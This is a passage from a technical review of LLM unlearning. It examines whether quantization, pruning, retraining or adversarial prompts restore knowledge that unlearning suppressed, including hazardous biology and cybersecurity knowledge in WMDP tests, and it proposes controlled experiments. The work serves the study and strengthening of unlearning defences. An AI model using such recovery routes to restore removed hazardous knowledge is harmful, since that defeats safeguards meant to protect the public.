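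Zhang and colleagues report that models unlearned with a constraint retain on average 21% of the forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. The two percentages seem to have different baselines. In their main example, gradient ascent with KL on BOOKS, retention rises from 13% to 89%. The 89% matches the unlearned model's 4-bit score of 75.6 divided by the original model's 4-bit score of 85.3, not by its full-precision score of 99.8. With the same baselines, averaging both scores in the table over the four constrained methods gives 23% and 86%, close to the published figures. If the full-precision original were the baseline throughout, the second average would be 62%. That is still a large recovery, but part of the rise to 83% comes from the original model's own losses at 4 bits. Complete forgetting also doesn't correspond to 0%, since models that never saw the forget set can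 answer some of the questions.

Rounding also restored knowledge that unlearning had damaged by accident. After NPO with KL on NEWS, the score on retain-set questions was 33.3. Quantizing to 4 bits raised it to 48.8, almost the same as the quantized original model's 48.2. NPO without a constraint had reduced the score to zero, and quantizing raised it to 27.9. Coarser weights wouldn't normally improve a model, so rounding probably reverses much of what unlearning did to it.

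These results used plain rounding, which needs no calibration data, so the effect doesn't require recalculated calibration choices. AWQ and GPTQ gave nearly the same scores on NEWS. For gradient ascent with KL, the verbatim score was 33.7 with AWQ, 33.2 with GPTQ and 33.8 with plain rounding.

Zhang and colleagues also used RWKU, a benchmark for making models forget famous people they learned about in their original training. After gradient ascent, 4-bit rounding raised the score on questions about these people from 27.6 to 49.3, compared with 76.4 before unlearning. After NPO, it raised the score only from 36.1 to 42.7. The effect extends beyond recently learned text, but its size varies a good deal.

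### Unchanged weights can still change the output

In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured how many weights round to the same value before and after unlearning. Unlearning with gradient difference changed the NEWS model's weights by an average of 0.00003. About 99% of the weights matched after rounding to 8 bits, and nearly all matched at 4 bits.

The 4-bit figure exaggerates the overlap because it uses a single rounding step of 0.268 for the whole model. Typical weights are around 0.01, so almost all of them would round to the same one or two values whatever unlearning did. Using a separate range for each matrix gives an overlap of 99.94%, but practical 4-bit methods often calculate a step for each small block of weights. If the largest weight in a block is about 0.03, the step is about 0.004, and an average change of 0.00003 would make roughly 0.7% of the weights round differently.

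Even with a 99% match, the model may behave differently than before. At 16 bits, 83% of the unlearned model's weights were identical to the original ones, yet its verbatim score had fallen from 42 to 0. The difference in behavior depends on the combined effect of the weights that change. Neither paper calculates this effect, but it can be worked out in a simple case.

Suppose the weights are spread evenly between rounding boundaries. A change of size d, smaller than the rounding step s, then has probability d/s of carrying a weight across a boundary, which changes the rounded weight by a full step. The average change after rounding is (d/s) × s = d, the same as before rounding. For example, if 100 weights each rise by 0.01 of a step, about 99 will round as before and one will rise by a full step, so their sum will rise by about one step, as it would without rounding.

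Now take an output that adds up 4,096 weights, each multiplied by an input of size 1, and change every weight by 0.01 of a step. If all the changes push the output in the same direction, it shifts by 41 steps at full precision. After rounding, about 41 weights move by a full step each, so the output still shifts by 41 steps on average, with a standard deviation of

√(4,096 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 6.4

The change in the output survives even though 99% of the weights are the same.

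If the changes partly cancel, the shift is much smaller. With 52.5% of them pushing the output up and 47.5% pushing it down, the net alignment is 5% and the shift is only 2 steps, well below the random variation, which is still 6.4 steps. This variation wouldn't make the model noticeably worse than any other quantized model, because rounding the original weights already adds an error of about 18 steps to the output (√(4,096/12)). The model would then behave much like the quantized original, as many of Zhang and colleagues' models did.

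For small changes, the ratio of shift to noise is roughly a√(nd/s), where a is the net alignment and n the number of inputs. Larger changes and smaller steps both improve it:

| Case | Change, in steps | Net alignment | Shift, in steps | Noise, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully aligned | 0.01 | 100% | 41 | 6.4 |
| Mostly canceling | 0.01 | 5% | 2 | 6.4 |
| Mostly canceling, change ten times larger | 0.10 | 5% | 20 | 19 |
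| Mostly canceling, rounded to 8 bits | 0.16 | 5% | 33 | 23 |

The last row uses the smaller 8-bit step as its unit. The calculation fits the difference between 4 and 8 bits as well as the original argument does, but it also implies that the direction of the weight changes can determine whether unlearning survives rounding.

The calculation assumes plain rounding with a fixed step, and weights whose positions between rounding boundaries are independent and evenly spread. The even spread is only approximate. For Mishra and Mehreen's 8-bit model, the calculation predicts that 0.2% of weights would round differently, but they measured 0.8%. GPTQ's corrections also make the rounding of one weight depend on others. The calculation also considers only one output at a time. Later layers combine thousands of outputs and could pick up a faint pattern shared by many of them, so some changes that look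 lost in one output may still affect the model's behavior.

### Small changes that survive

Gradient ascent used the same learning rate and number of epochs as the other five methods, but 4-bit rounding repaired none of the damage from gradient ascent. A low learning rate therefore doesn't guarantee that rounding will remove a change. Gradient ascent may have kept pushing the weights in one direction, while the constrained methods balanced two objectives. If so, the constrained changes would be smaller and less consistent in direction. Zhang and colleagues don't report the size or direction of any method's changes.

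Fine-tuning added the knowledge that the models were supposed to forget at the same learning rate that unlearning later used, 0.00001. If small changes vanish at 4 bits, this knowledge should vanish too. We can estimate how much survived from the difference in scores between the model before unlearning and the one that never saw the forget set. On BOOKS, the difference in verbatim scores is 85.5 points at full precision and 71.7 at 4 bits, so 84% of it remains. The share is 42% for BOOKS questions, 42% for NEWS verbatim text and 60% for NEWS questions.

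Rounding thus preserved much of what fine-tuning had added while removing much of what unlearning had done. Fine-tuning used more text per epoch, since it included both the forget set and the retain set. Its changes may therefore have been larger, or they may have been better aligned because fine-tuning only trained the model to make the text more likely. The published scores can't separate these explanations.

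Edits give similar evidence. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues edited Llama-3 8B by fine-tuning, no weight can have moved by much more than 0.00025, about 6% of a 4-bit step of 0.004. Edit success was still 0.95 after 4-bit AWQ and 0.79 after 4-bit GPTQ. Part of each edit was in the output head, which quantizers often leave at full precision, so the edits may not have depended entirely on rounded weights.

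LoRA edits, made with a much higher learning rate, survived quantization less well than fine-tuning edits. Edit success was 0.46 for LoRA and 0.70 for fine-tuning after 3-bit AWQ, and 0.08 and 0.27 after 3-bit GPTQ. LoRA changed only attention matrices, so the edits differed in location as well as size, but larger updates aren't enough to protect an edit.

### Raising the learning rate

If rounding removes unlearning because the updates are too small, larger updates should survive. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a method called SURE, which raises the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0001. To limit the damage, it updates only the parts of the model where the forget loss has the largest gradients. Depending on the method, these were the top 10% or the top 1% of modules on BOOKS. Each cell gives the BOOKS verbatim score at full precision and then at 4 bits:

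| Method | Without SURE | With SURE |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, retain loss | 0.0 / 17.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, KL | 23.8 / 75.6 | 16.6 / 16.4 |
| NPO, retain loss | 3.2 / 66.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| NPO, KL | 22.6 / 70.9 | 17.6 / 16.1 |

(Some of the full-precision scores without SURE differ from those in the main results, although the 4-bit scores are identical. The full-precision scores may come from different runs.)

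With SURE, rounding no longer brought back the text. This supports the hypothesis, but the experiment changed three things at once: the learning rate, which parts of the model were updated, and in most cases the weight of the retain term. Zhang and colleagues also ran SURE without restricting updates to selected modules, but only at full precision, so that test doesn't show which change protected the unlearning from rounding.

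SURE's results are less impressive on the question scores. At 4 bits, NPO with KL scored 36.9 with SURE and 34.2 without it. With SURE, the model had already scored 37.8 at full precision, so it hadn't forgotten much that rounding could restore.

SURE also had drawbacks. The model scored 33.6% on a test of truthfulness before unlearning and 0.2% after gradient ascent with the retain loss and SURE. For both KL methods, scores on retain-set questions had stayed above 50 after 4-bit rounding without SURE, but with it, rounding lowered them from 46.5 to 35.5 and from 49.4 to 34.9. Larger updates seem to make unwanted changes survive rounding along with the intended ones.

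### Conflicting results for RMU

Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that RMU's unlearning survived quantization, while Zhang and colleagues found that quantization brought back much of the forgotten text.

| | Kolbeinsson and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3 8B | ICLM-7B, fine-tuned on BOOKS |
| Knowledge to forget | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | Harry Potter novels |
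| Test | Choosing one of four answers | Continuing a passage |
| Score before unlearning | 0.58 | 99.8 |
| After RMU | 0.29 | 14.2 |
| After RMU and quantization | 0.29 (4-bit AWQ), 0.27 (4-bit GPTQ) | 50.5 |
| Other knowledge after RMU | 57% on MMLU | 0.0 on retain-set questions |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Kolbeinsson and colleagues overlooking utility preservation. That explanation is not convincing for RMU, which has its own retain term. Kolbeinsson and colleagues also measured MMLU, and their unlearned model kept most of its original score of 62%.

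Zhang and colleagues' model failed to preserve utility after RMU. It scored zero on retain-set questions, and its fluency score fell from 573 to 69, which suggests extremely repetitive text. Quantization raised these scores to 41.8 and 690. Much of what quantization reversed was therefore a general breakdown, which Kolbeinsson and colleagues' model did not have.

This makes some of the apparent recovery misleading. On questions about the novels, the RMU model's score rose from 0.0 to 29.3 after quantization. But a model never trained on the novels scores 28.9 at full precision and 24.1 at 4 bits, so most of the rise could come from the RMU model writing coherent answers again. The verbatim score is better evidence that quantization recovered the novels' text, because 50.5 is far above the 13.6 of a quantized model never trained on them.

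The type of test may also contribute. A model could recover fragments of a text without recovering enough to answer a technical question correctly, and a multiple-choice score might not reflect that partial recovery. It is less clear whether the source of the knowledge matters. The novels came from recent fine-tuning and the hazardous knowledge from the original training, but the knowledge of famous people in RWKU also came from the original training, and some of it returned at 4 bits.

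Update size remains a possible explanation. Zhang and colleagues searched learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.00005 for RMU, but no one appears to have compared how far the weights moved in the two studies. In the earlier study, RMU changed only one layer, and such concentrated changes might have crossed more rounding boundaries. Comparing two models unlearned at different learning rates, with the same data and test, would be more informative than either published result.

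The studies also report different results for gradient difference at 8 bits. Zhang and colleagues saw little effect on NEWS, where the retain-set score fell from 34.2 to 33.6. In the other study, 8-bit rounding sharply lowered the unlearned model's MMLU score. Lost updates can't explain that drop, because undoing the unlearning updates should have raised the score toward the original model's. The unlearned model seems to have been fragile, which suggests a rival explanation based on the sharpness of the loss.

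### QUAIL and KUDA

Two methods from 2026 claim to make unlearning survive quantization, but neither isolates the size of the weight changes.

Mishra and Mehreen's QUAIL adds a penalty to gradient difference. The penalty applies whenever a logit, the number a model assigns to each possible next token, is less than 0.5 away from its original value on forget-set text. They reason that a large change in the logits requires weight changes large enough to cross rounding boundaries. But many tiny weight changes in the same direction can also add up to a large change in the logits, as in the example with 4,096 inputs. Mishra and Mehreen also don't measure the overlap in rounded weights for models trained with the penalty, so it's unclear whether the penalty moved the weights further.

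The results on NEWS don't show a clear benefit either:

| Model at 4 bits | Verbatim score | Question score |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 36.2 | 54.4 |
| Gradient difference | 24.4 | 49.5 |
| QUAIL, best of ten settings | 24.2 | 47.4 |
| QUAIL, setting the paper highlights | 35.0 | 49.7 |

Nine of the ten settings gave a higher verbatim score than gradient difference without the penalty, meaning that the model reproduced more of the text. The highlighted setting had already forgotten less at full precision, where it scored 26.1, compared with 0 for gradient difference without the penalty. On a second dataset, of tweets labeled as misinformation or fact, the original model scored 16.2 and both unlearned models scored higher at either precision, so there was no successful forgetting for quantization to undo.

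*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has better results. It trains a model to turn its hidden states for forget-set text away from their original directions. It changes only the MLP output matrices in four adjacent layers, and projects the gradient onto directions that retain-set inputs hardly use, much as AlphaEdit does for edits. Each table cell gives the score at full precision and then at 4 bits. The WMDP scores cover only the biology part.

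| Model and test | Forget-set score | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| ICLM-7B, BOOKS verbatim | 0.05 / 1.56 | 62.0 / 48.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, NEWS verbatim | 8.7 / 7.9 | 53.1 / 49.1 |
| Zephyr 7B, WMDP | 29.9 / 29.3 | 57.1 / 54.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WMDP | 29.2 / 25.5 | 60.6 / 52.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, WMDP | 28.4 / 26.7 | 68.9 / 65.1 |

Knowledge didn't return on either benchmark, so text continuation can't be the only reason RMU's unlearning failed in Zhang and colleagues' test. On BOOKS, KUDA used the same model, learning rate and number of epochs as Zhang and colleagues' six methods. Rounding to 4 bits restored most of the text after three of those methods but almost none after KUDA, so the learning rate alone doesn't determine whether unlearning survives rounding. The total size of the weight changes may still have differed.

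One possibility is that KUDA's weight changes cancel each other less. In a test with closely related forget and retain data, the gradients of its two objectives stayed nearly at right angles, while RMU's were mostly between 90 and 120 degrees apart, so they partly opposed each other. If KUDA's weight changes are more aligned as a result, more of them could survive rounding. This is a guess, because the study reports neither the size of the weight changes nor their alignment. It also doesn't quantize models unlearned with other methods, so comparing KUDA with them means relying on Zhang and colleagues' separate experiments.

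### When the weights are already rounded

The argument that the average change survives depends on some weights being close to a rounding boundary. Right after quantization, none are, because every weight is at an allowed value in the middle of its rounding interval. If the allowed values stay the same, a second rounding reverses every change smaller than half a step, as in the earlier example with two rounds of rounding. In the case with 4,096 fully aligned changes, the output would shift by 41 steps if the intervention came before quantization, but not at all if it came between two rounds of quantization.

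Small interventions should therefore work better before quantization than after it when the model is recompressed. The 4-bit GPTQ results are consistent with this, since fine-tuning edits and RMU both worked better when applied first. This could also help explain why compressing with GPTQ first makes edits worse, which the linear account of recomputed choices did not explain.

The AWQ results contradict the prediction. At 3 bits, fine-tuning edits worked perfectly when made between two rounds of AWQ, but less well when made before AWQ. With typical weights, half a 3-bit step is about 0.004, more than ten times the largest change those edits could have made to a weight, so the second round should have erased every change to the rounded layers if it used the same allowed values. The edits may have survived in the output head and final normalization, which were not rounded, or AWQ may have chosen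 new scales that moved the rounding boundaries. The output head can't be the whole explanation, because the same edits mostly failed between two rounds of 3-bit GPTQ, with a success of 0.10. It could account for both results only if GPTQ's second round also disrupted the layers that feed it.

Q-MUL, from 2025, is one of the newer methods that apply unlearning directly to quantized networks. It gives forget-set examples labels similar to the correct ones instead of random labels, and adjusts how much each gradient contributes. Mishra and Mehreen describe these changes as a response to noisy labels and unbalanced gradients, which do more harm in quantized networks. This is a different problem from updates being lost in rounding. A method that works on a quantized network could still fail if a developer stores its changes at higher precision and then rounds them again.

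## Knowledge that is hidden or moved rather than removed

Rounding can bring back unlearned text only if the weights still contain it, because rounding adds no information about the text. The same reasoning applies to Llama-3 8B, which regained most of its WMDP accuracy when unrelated LoRA edits were applied after unlearning with gradient difference. In both cases, unlearning must have left much of the knowledge in the model and only stopped the model from using it.

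According to the hidden-knowledge hypothesis, order matters because the first intervention suppresses old knowledge or changes how the model stores it, which changes the effect of the second intervention. If unlearning comes first and only suppresses the knowledge, compression may undo the suppression. If compression comes first, the model may store or use the knowledge differently, so an unlearning method that worked on the original model may fail on the compressed one.

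For example, suppose a model's score for a forgotten answer is the sum of 5 from its old weights and −5 from unlearning. The total is zero, the same as in a model that never learned the answer. If a later intervention halves the contribution from unlearning, the score rises to 2.5. A model that never learned the answer has no contribution from old weights to recover.

Ordinary tests can't distinguish knowledge that was removed from knowledge that is only hidden, so researchers use recovery tests. They change the model in a way that teaches it nothing about the forgotten material, such as compressing the model or fine-tuning it on unrelated text, and check whether the knowledge returns. If it does, the model still had it. A failed recovery doesn't prove removal, because some other change might still recover the knowledge. Retraining on part of the forget set is harder to interpret, because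 it can teach the knowledge again as well as uncover it.

*Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) steers a model's activations for a known person towards those for someone the model has never encountered. It does this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into separate features. It reports that this made models forget in their internal representations, which methods that suppress outputs failed to do. This is probably closer to removal than suppressing outputs is, but much of the old information can stay in the weights even when the activations change.

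### Why suppression could be fragile

A suppressed state may be fragile if the loss around it is sharp. Let L be the forget loss, which is low when the model no longer predicts the forgotten text. A small change δ in the weights changes the loss by approximately

L(θ + δ) − L(θ) ≈ gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient and H the Hessian. If δ is random noise with variance σ² in each weight, the first term averages to zero, and the average rise in the loss is

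½σ² tr(H)

The trace, tr(H), is the sum of the curvature in all directions, so it is one measure of sharpness. Noise with σ = 0.001 raises the loss by 0.2 when the trace is 400,000 and by 2 when it is 4 million. Two models can therefore seem to have forgotten a text equally well but respond very differently to the same noise.

Rounding resembles this kind of noise. If the weights are spread evenly between rounding boundaries, the rounding error has variance s²/12, where s is the quantization step. Going from 8 bits to 4 makes the step 16 times larger, so by this formula the average rise in the loss is 256 times larger. Sharpness could therefore explain why forgotten text returned at 4 bits but not at 8. Zhang and colleagues attributed this difference to small updates being lost in rounding.

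If sharpness is the cause, other disturbances of similar size, such as pruning, should also bring knowledge back, but the evidence from pruning is mixed. After unlearning with gradient difference, Wanda at 45% sparsity raised WMDP accuracy from 0.26 to 0.46, while SparseGPT at the same sparsity raised it only to 0.28. SparseGPT corrects the remaining weights, which may also preserve the suppression. Neither pruning method reversed unlearning by RMU, so suppression is not always this fragile.

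Noise also disturbs the weights that hold the knowledge, so it isn't obvious that it should restore anything. Long training may store knowledge in a way that tolerates small changes, while a short unlearning run may suppress it less stably. Original models lose little when quantized to 4 bits, which fits this explanation.

A sharp loss can also mean that rounding damages the model instead of restoring forgotten knowledge. When Llama-3 8B was unlearned with gradient difference and then rounded to 8 bits, it lost much of its general ability, and its WMDP score stayed at chance. The loss on ordinary text may have been sharp, rather than the forget loss.

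### Unlearning designed for flatter solutions

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, tested whether unlearning lasts better when the forget loss is flatter. Their main method was sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which minimizes the loss at the worst point near the current weights:

min over θ of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ)] + λL_retain(θ)

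For a small distance ρ, the worst change points along the gradient. At each step, SAM moves the weights a distance ρ in that direction, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. The forget term is approximately L_forget + ρ‖∇L_forget‖, so the method favors weights where the loss and its gradient are both small.

They also tried four other ways to smooth the loss: adding random noise to the weights during unlearning, penalizing the size of the gradient, penalizing curvature along the gradient, and averaging the weights from several points in the run. They applied each to NPO on Zephyr 7B, using the biology part of WMDP, and then briefly retrained the models on samples of the forget set. The table gives WMDP accuracy, so lower scores mean more forgetting.

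| Method | MMLU after unlearning | WMDP after unlearning | Small sample | Medium sample | Large sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| With SAM | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| With random noise | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| With curvature penalty | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| With gradient penalty | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
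| With weight averaging | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

All five additions slowed the recovery, but none prevented it. SAM worked best overall, and its advantage was larger when the retraining went over the small sample repeatedly, in which case accuracy reached 0.41 with SAM and 0.63 without it. SAM seems to make suppression harder to undo, but the scores don't measure how much of the knowledge it removed.

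Two other tests are more informative about hidden knowledge because they don't show the model any of the forget set. In the first, the SAM version kept more of its unlearning than plain NPO did after fine-tuning on news, grade-school math or film reviews. In the second, Fan and colleagues used adversarial prompts, which leave the weights unchanged. The prompts recovered a good deal of knowledge from the plain NPO model, so it must still have been there, but none from the versions trained with SAM or random noise. On these prompts, the plain NPO model's predictions for the first few tokens were close to the original model's, which suggests that NPO had hardly changed how the model begins an answer.

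SAM also helped RMU and gradient difference resist retraining. RMU preserved more general ability than the other methods, with an MMLU score of 0.57 compared with about 0.45, but retraining reversed its unlearning more easily than that of NPO with SAM. Fan and colleagues attribute this to RMU changing only three layers, while retraining can change all of them. In tests by Kolbeinsson and colleagues, RMU's unlearning survived pruning and quantization. A model that withstands compression may therefore still be easy to retrain.

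*Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) extends sharpness-aware training to models that take images as well as text, with the aim of unlearning hallucinations. The method is also designed to withstand relearning.

### Flatness and quantization

The main experiments by Fan and colleagues don't include quantization. Their closest test of random weight noise plots a model's loss on the forget set as its weights move along two random directions. The plain NPO model sits on a narrow peak in loss, where a small move in either direction makes the text more predictable again. The smoothed versions have much broader peaks. This supports the idea that random changes can undo suppression, but they don't match the size of these moves to the rounding error from quantization, and a change in loss doesn't show whether the model can answer questions again.

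A rough calculation suggests that SAM may not protect against rounding as well as it protects against retraining. Fan and colleagues set ρ to 0.01 because 0.001 helped little and 0.1 interfered with unlearning. Rounding to 4 bits with a step of 0.004 changes a typical weight by about 0.0012. Across seven billion weights, that adds up to a distance of about 97, nearly 10,000 times ρ.

The comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because rounding errors have no preferred direction. Only about 0.0012 of that distance typically lies along any one direction, such as the gradient, and SAM prepares the model for a larger change than that along the gradient. But rounding also moves the weights in billions of other directions, which SAM does not target. Training with random noise does target them, since it minimizes approximately

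L_forget + ½σ² tr(H)

It might therefore protect unlearning from quantization better than SAM does, even though SAM held up better against retraining.

### Why a pruned model may be harder to unlearn

When compression comes first, unlearning acts on a model that has already changed. Pruning with Wanda at 45% sparsity and then applying RMU left WMDP accuracy at 0.39, compared with 0.29 in the reverse order and 0.50 with pruning alone. RMU removed about 88% of the original model's accuracy above the 25% expected by chance, but only 44% of the pruned model's.

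Kolbeinsson and colleagues suggest that compression may alter how a model encodes knowledge and so make targeted changes harder. They did not measure this, and several other explanations are possible.

One possible explanation is that a pruned model has less spare capacity, which could make it harder for RMU to change the hidden states for hazardous text without disturbing the hidden states for other text. But capacity can't explain the differences between compression methods. At the same sparsity, accuracy after RMU was 0.31 with SparseGPT, much lower than with Wanda. At 4 bits, it was 0.27 with AWQ and 0.45 with GPTQ.

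Relocated knowledge explains only half of this pattern. GPTQ and SparseGPT make corrections that could spread a fact across different weights, while AWQ and Wanda don't. This fits the larger gap for GPTQ than for AWQ, but it also predicts a larger gap for SparseGPT than for Wanda, and Wanda's gap was larger. Wanda can't move a fact into other weights, though it could make the model rely more on some of the weights it keeps.

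RMU's settings are a simpler explanation. Kolbeinsson and colleagues chose them for Llama-3 8B by searching over five retain weights, two layers and five training lengths, and they don't report a new search for compressed models. They found RMU quite sensitive to these choices, with most combinations either having no effect or badly damaging the model. RMU may therefore have been too weak for the pruned model. The other scores fit this, because RMU left the pruned model's MMLU accuracy at 0.52 and barely changed its perplexity, from 7.52 to 7.55, while it lowered the original model's MMLU accuracy from 0.62 to 0.57.

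All three explanations assume that RMU failed when it was applied to the pruned model. But the published score was measured after a second round of pruning, which may have undone unlearning that had worked. Pruning didn't undo the unlearning when RMU was applied first, so this explanation would require RMU to make a more fragile change when it starts from a pruned model. Scores measured between RMU and the second pruning would show whether this happened, but the published tables don't include them.

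### When pruning makes unlearning easier

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, found nearly the opposite in image classifiers, and they recommend pruning before unlearning. In their main experiments, they removed the smallest 95% of the weights from a ResNet-18 model that sorts images from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, and compared unlearning on the pruned and unpruned models.

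Their goal was to match a model retrained without the forget set. They tested gradient ascent and three other methods:

- Fine-tuning trains only on the remaining data and relies on the model to forget the rest.
- Fisher forgetting adds random noise to the weights, scaled according to their importance for the remaining data.
- Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would have differed if training had left the forget set out.

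The table shows the results of using each method to make a model forget one whole class. The average gap covers accuracy on the forgotten, remaining and test images, plus a test of whether an attacker would still identify the forgotten images as training data. Each cell gives the result for the unpruned model, then the pruned one.

| Method | Forgotten images misclassified (%) | Average gap from retraining (points) |
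|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 22.5 / 73.6 | 25.8 / 11.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 93.1 / 98.1 | 7.1 / 6.4 |
| Fisher forgetting | 79.9 / 94.8 | 5.3 / 2.0 |
| Influence unlearning | 87.8 / 99.5 | 5.4 / 1.1 |

Pruning brought every method closer to retraining. This was also true when the forget set was a random tenth of the training images, but the improvement was smaller for every method except gradient ascent.

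Jia and colleagues support this with a theoretical limit on the error of gradient ascent when it removes a single training example. The distance between the unlearned and retrained weights is at most of order

η² t ‖m ⊙ (θ_t − θ₀)‖ σ(m)

where η is the step size, t the number of training steps, and θ_t − θ₀ the distance that training moved the weights. The mask m keeps only the unpruned weights, and σ(m) is the largest curvature among them. Pruning shortens the vector in the middle. If training had moved every weight equally, keeping 5% of them would reduce its length to √0.05, or 22%. The actual reduction may be smaller, because magnitude pruning keeps the largest weights and these may have moved the most. A lower limit also doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

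The benefit depended on how the researchers chose the mask. Iterative magnitude pruning, which alternates between training and pruning, didn't help, and unlearning got worse as the pruning removed more weights. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the method's heavy reliance on the training data, including the data the model is supposed to forget. *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also found that the data to be deleted affects which weights pruning keeps. It proposes an "un-pruning" step to estimate the mask that the retained data alone would have produced.

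A mask can therefore preserve traces of the forget set even if unlearning changes the remaining weights. This might make unlearning harder in a language model pruned with Wanda, since the mask depends on weights shaped partly by training on hazardous material. But SparseGPT's mask also depends on such weights, and RMU worked better after SparseGPT.

The classifier and language model experiments differ in several ways that could explain their opposite results:

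| | Jia and colleagues | Kolbeinsson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | ResNet-18 | Llama-3 8B |
| Pruning | 95%, smallest weights | 45%, Wanda |
| Accuracy before and after pruning | 94.8% / 91.8% on test images, after retraining | 62% / 52% on MMLU |
| Material to forget | One image class, or random training images | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity |
| Unlearning method | Four methods, including gradient ascent | RMU |
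| Goal | Match a retrained model | Accuracy close to chance |

The classifier could lose 95% of its weights with little loss in performance, so it had far more spare capacity than Llama-3 8B. The goals also differ. A classifier retrained without a random tenth of the images still recognizes about 95% of the omitted images, because it has learned from similar ones. Driving accuracy on those images down to chance would therefore count as a failure.

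The two studies agree better on gradient ascent, which both used. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues pruned Llama-3 8B to 45% sparsity with SparseGPT, WMDP accuracy was 0.31 with pruning first and 0.42 with gradient ascent first. But MMLU accuracy was also lower with pruning first (0.33 compared with 0.45), so much of the extra forgetting was probably general damage to the model. Jia and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they used gradient ascent to remove a class from an image classifier. Pruning made gradient ascent more effective at removing the class, but accuracy on the remaining images fell from 92.6% to 87.7%. With Wanda instead of SparseGPT, the order of pruning and gradient ascent made almost no difference on Llama-3 8B.

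Pruning first may therefore strengthen the effect of an aggressive method like gradient ascent but weaken that of RMU, whose retain term limits how far it changes the model. The unlearning method could matter as much as whether the model is a classifier or a language model.

### Whether compression erases facts or displaces them

If compression hides knowledge instead of erasing it, a compressed model should still contain facts that it no longer produces in ordinary tests. Kolbeinsson and colleagues cite earlier studies of what models lose through compression, including work by Hoang and colleagues on whether compressed language models forget knowledge, but say the relationship between compression and changes in knowledge remains underexplored.

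*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared compressed models with their originals on more than 40 datasets and reports that compression largely preserves factual knowledge but harms multi-step reasoning much more. In its results, Llama 3.1 8B kept 84% of its original performance on knowledge tests and 40% on reasoning tests after Wanda removed half its weights. With 4-bit AWQ quantization, it kept nearly 100% and 87%, respectively.

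The 84% figure probably overstates how much factual knowledge survived pruning. It is an average over several multiple-choice tests, some of them about common sense, and it includes points a model could get by guessing. On MMLU alone, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 40.6%. Since guessing gives 25%, the pruned model kept only about 43% of its accuracy above chance. On grade-school math, where guessing hardly helps, accuracy fell from 76.8% to 19.5%, so the model kept about 25% of it. Knowledge still survived better than reasoning, but by a smaller margin than in the published averages.

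These scores can't show whether the pruned model lost the facts or still stores them but fails to retrieve or use them. Von Rad and colleagues also improved reasoning in pruned models by up to 50%, in relative terms, by choosing calibration data suited to the task. But changing the calibration data changes which weights pruning removes from the original model. The improvement therefore shows that a different pruned model can keep more of the ability, but it doesn't show that the first pruned model still had that ability.

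AWQ at 4 bits lowered the model's MMLU accuracy by only 0.2 points, so there is little lost knowledge to explain. More knowledge could be hidden after pruning with Wanda. To show that a Wanda-pruned model still contains facts missing from its answers, researchers would have to recover them without training the model on them again, as in the recovery tests for unlearning.

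## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

Most published order tests report only final scores, and the same score often fits several explanations. To separate the explanations, an experiment has to change one suspected cause while holding the others fixed. The table shows what each explanation predicts for such an experiment. Unless a cell names another source, the results come from Kolbeinsson and colleagues' tests on Llama-3 8B.

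| Explanation | Prediction | What would count against it | A result that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping parameters | The order gap grows with the share of common weights, at equal key overlap | The gap stays the same on separate weights | MEMIT edits suffer from gradient difference in other layers |
| Shared representations | The gap grows with key overlap, even on separate weights | Facts with orthogonal keys show equally large gaps | AlphaEdit's projection reduces damage to other facts (Fang, Jiang and colleagues) |
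| Recomputed compression choices | The gap disappears if the mask stays fixed | The gap remains with a fixed mask | Wanda gives similar perplexity before and after 6-bit rounding (Harma and colleagues) |
| Edits fitted to surviving weights | The gap disappears if both orders use one stored edit | The gap remains with a stored edit | Fine-tuning edits survive 55% sparsity far better on an already pruned model |
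| Small changes lost in rounding | Rounding restores knowledge, but equally large random noise doesn't | Noise restores just as much | Forgotten text returns at 4 bits but not at 8 (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Hidden knowledge | Many disturbances restore knowledge without teaching it | A model that never had the knowledge gains just as much | Unrelated LoRA edits raise WMDP accuracy from 0.26 to 0.54 |

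Several of these mechanisms can act together, so support for one explanation doesn't rule out the others. For example, LoRA edits may have uncovered hidden knowledge by changing the same weights that gradient difference changed.

### Controls that every test needs

Order sensitivity is an absolute difference, so noise makes it positive on average even when order has no effect. If each of two scores has a standard error of 0.03, the average order sensitivity from noise alone is about 0.034. Signed differences avoid this problem because positive and negative errors cancel when averaged over repeated runs.

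Each repeat should use a new random seed, batch of edits and calibration text, and keep them the same for both orders. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, four runs per order would usually be enough to detect a gap of 0.1 between the orders, but detecting a gap of 0.03 would take about 44. *DurableUn* (2026), a study of how quantization restores unlearned knowledge, used three seeds. With three seeds, an order test this noisy could reliably detect only gaps above about 0.11.

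Experimenters also need to compare one round of compression with two, without any editing or unlearning, because recompression gives the two orders different numbers of rounds. For Wanda, the two results should be identical. The weights removed in the first round have a score of zero, so a second round at the same sparsity removes the same ones. Any difference would suggest an error in the code. A second round of quantization can change the model even without such an error, and this control would measure the change.

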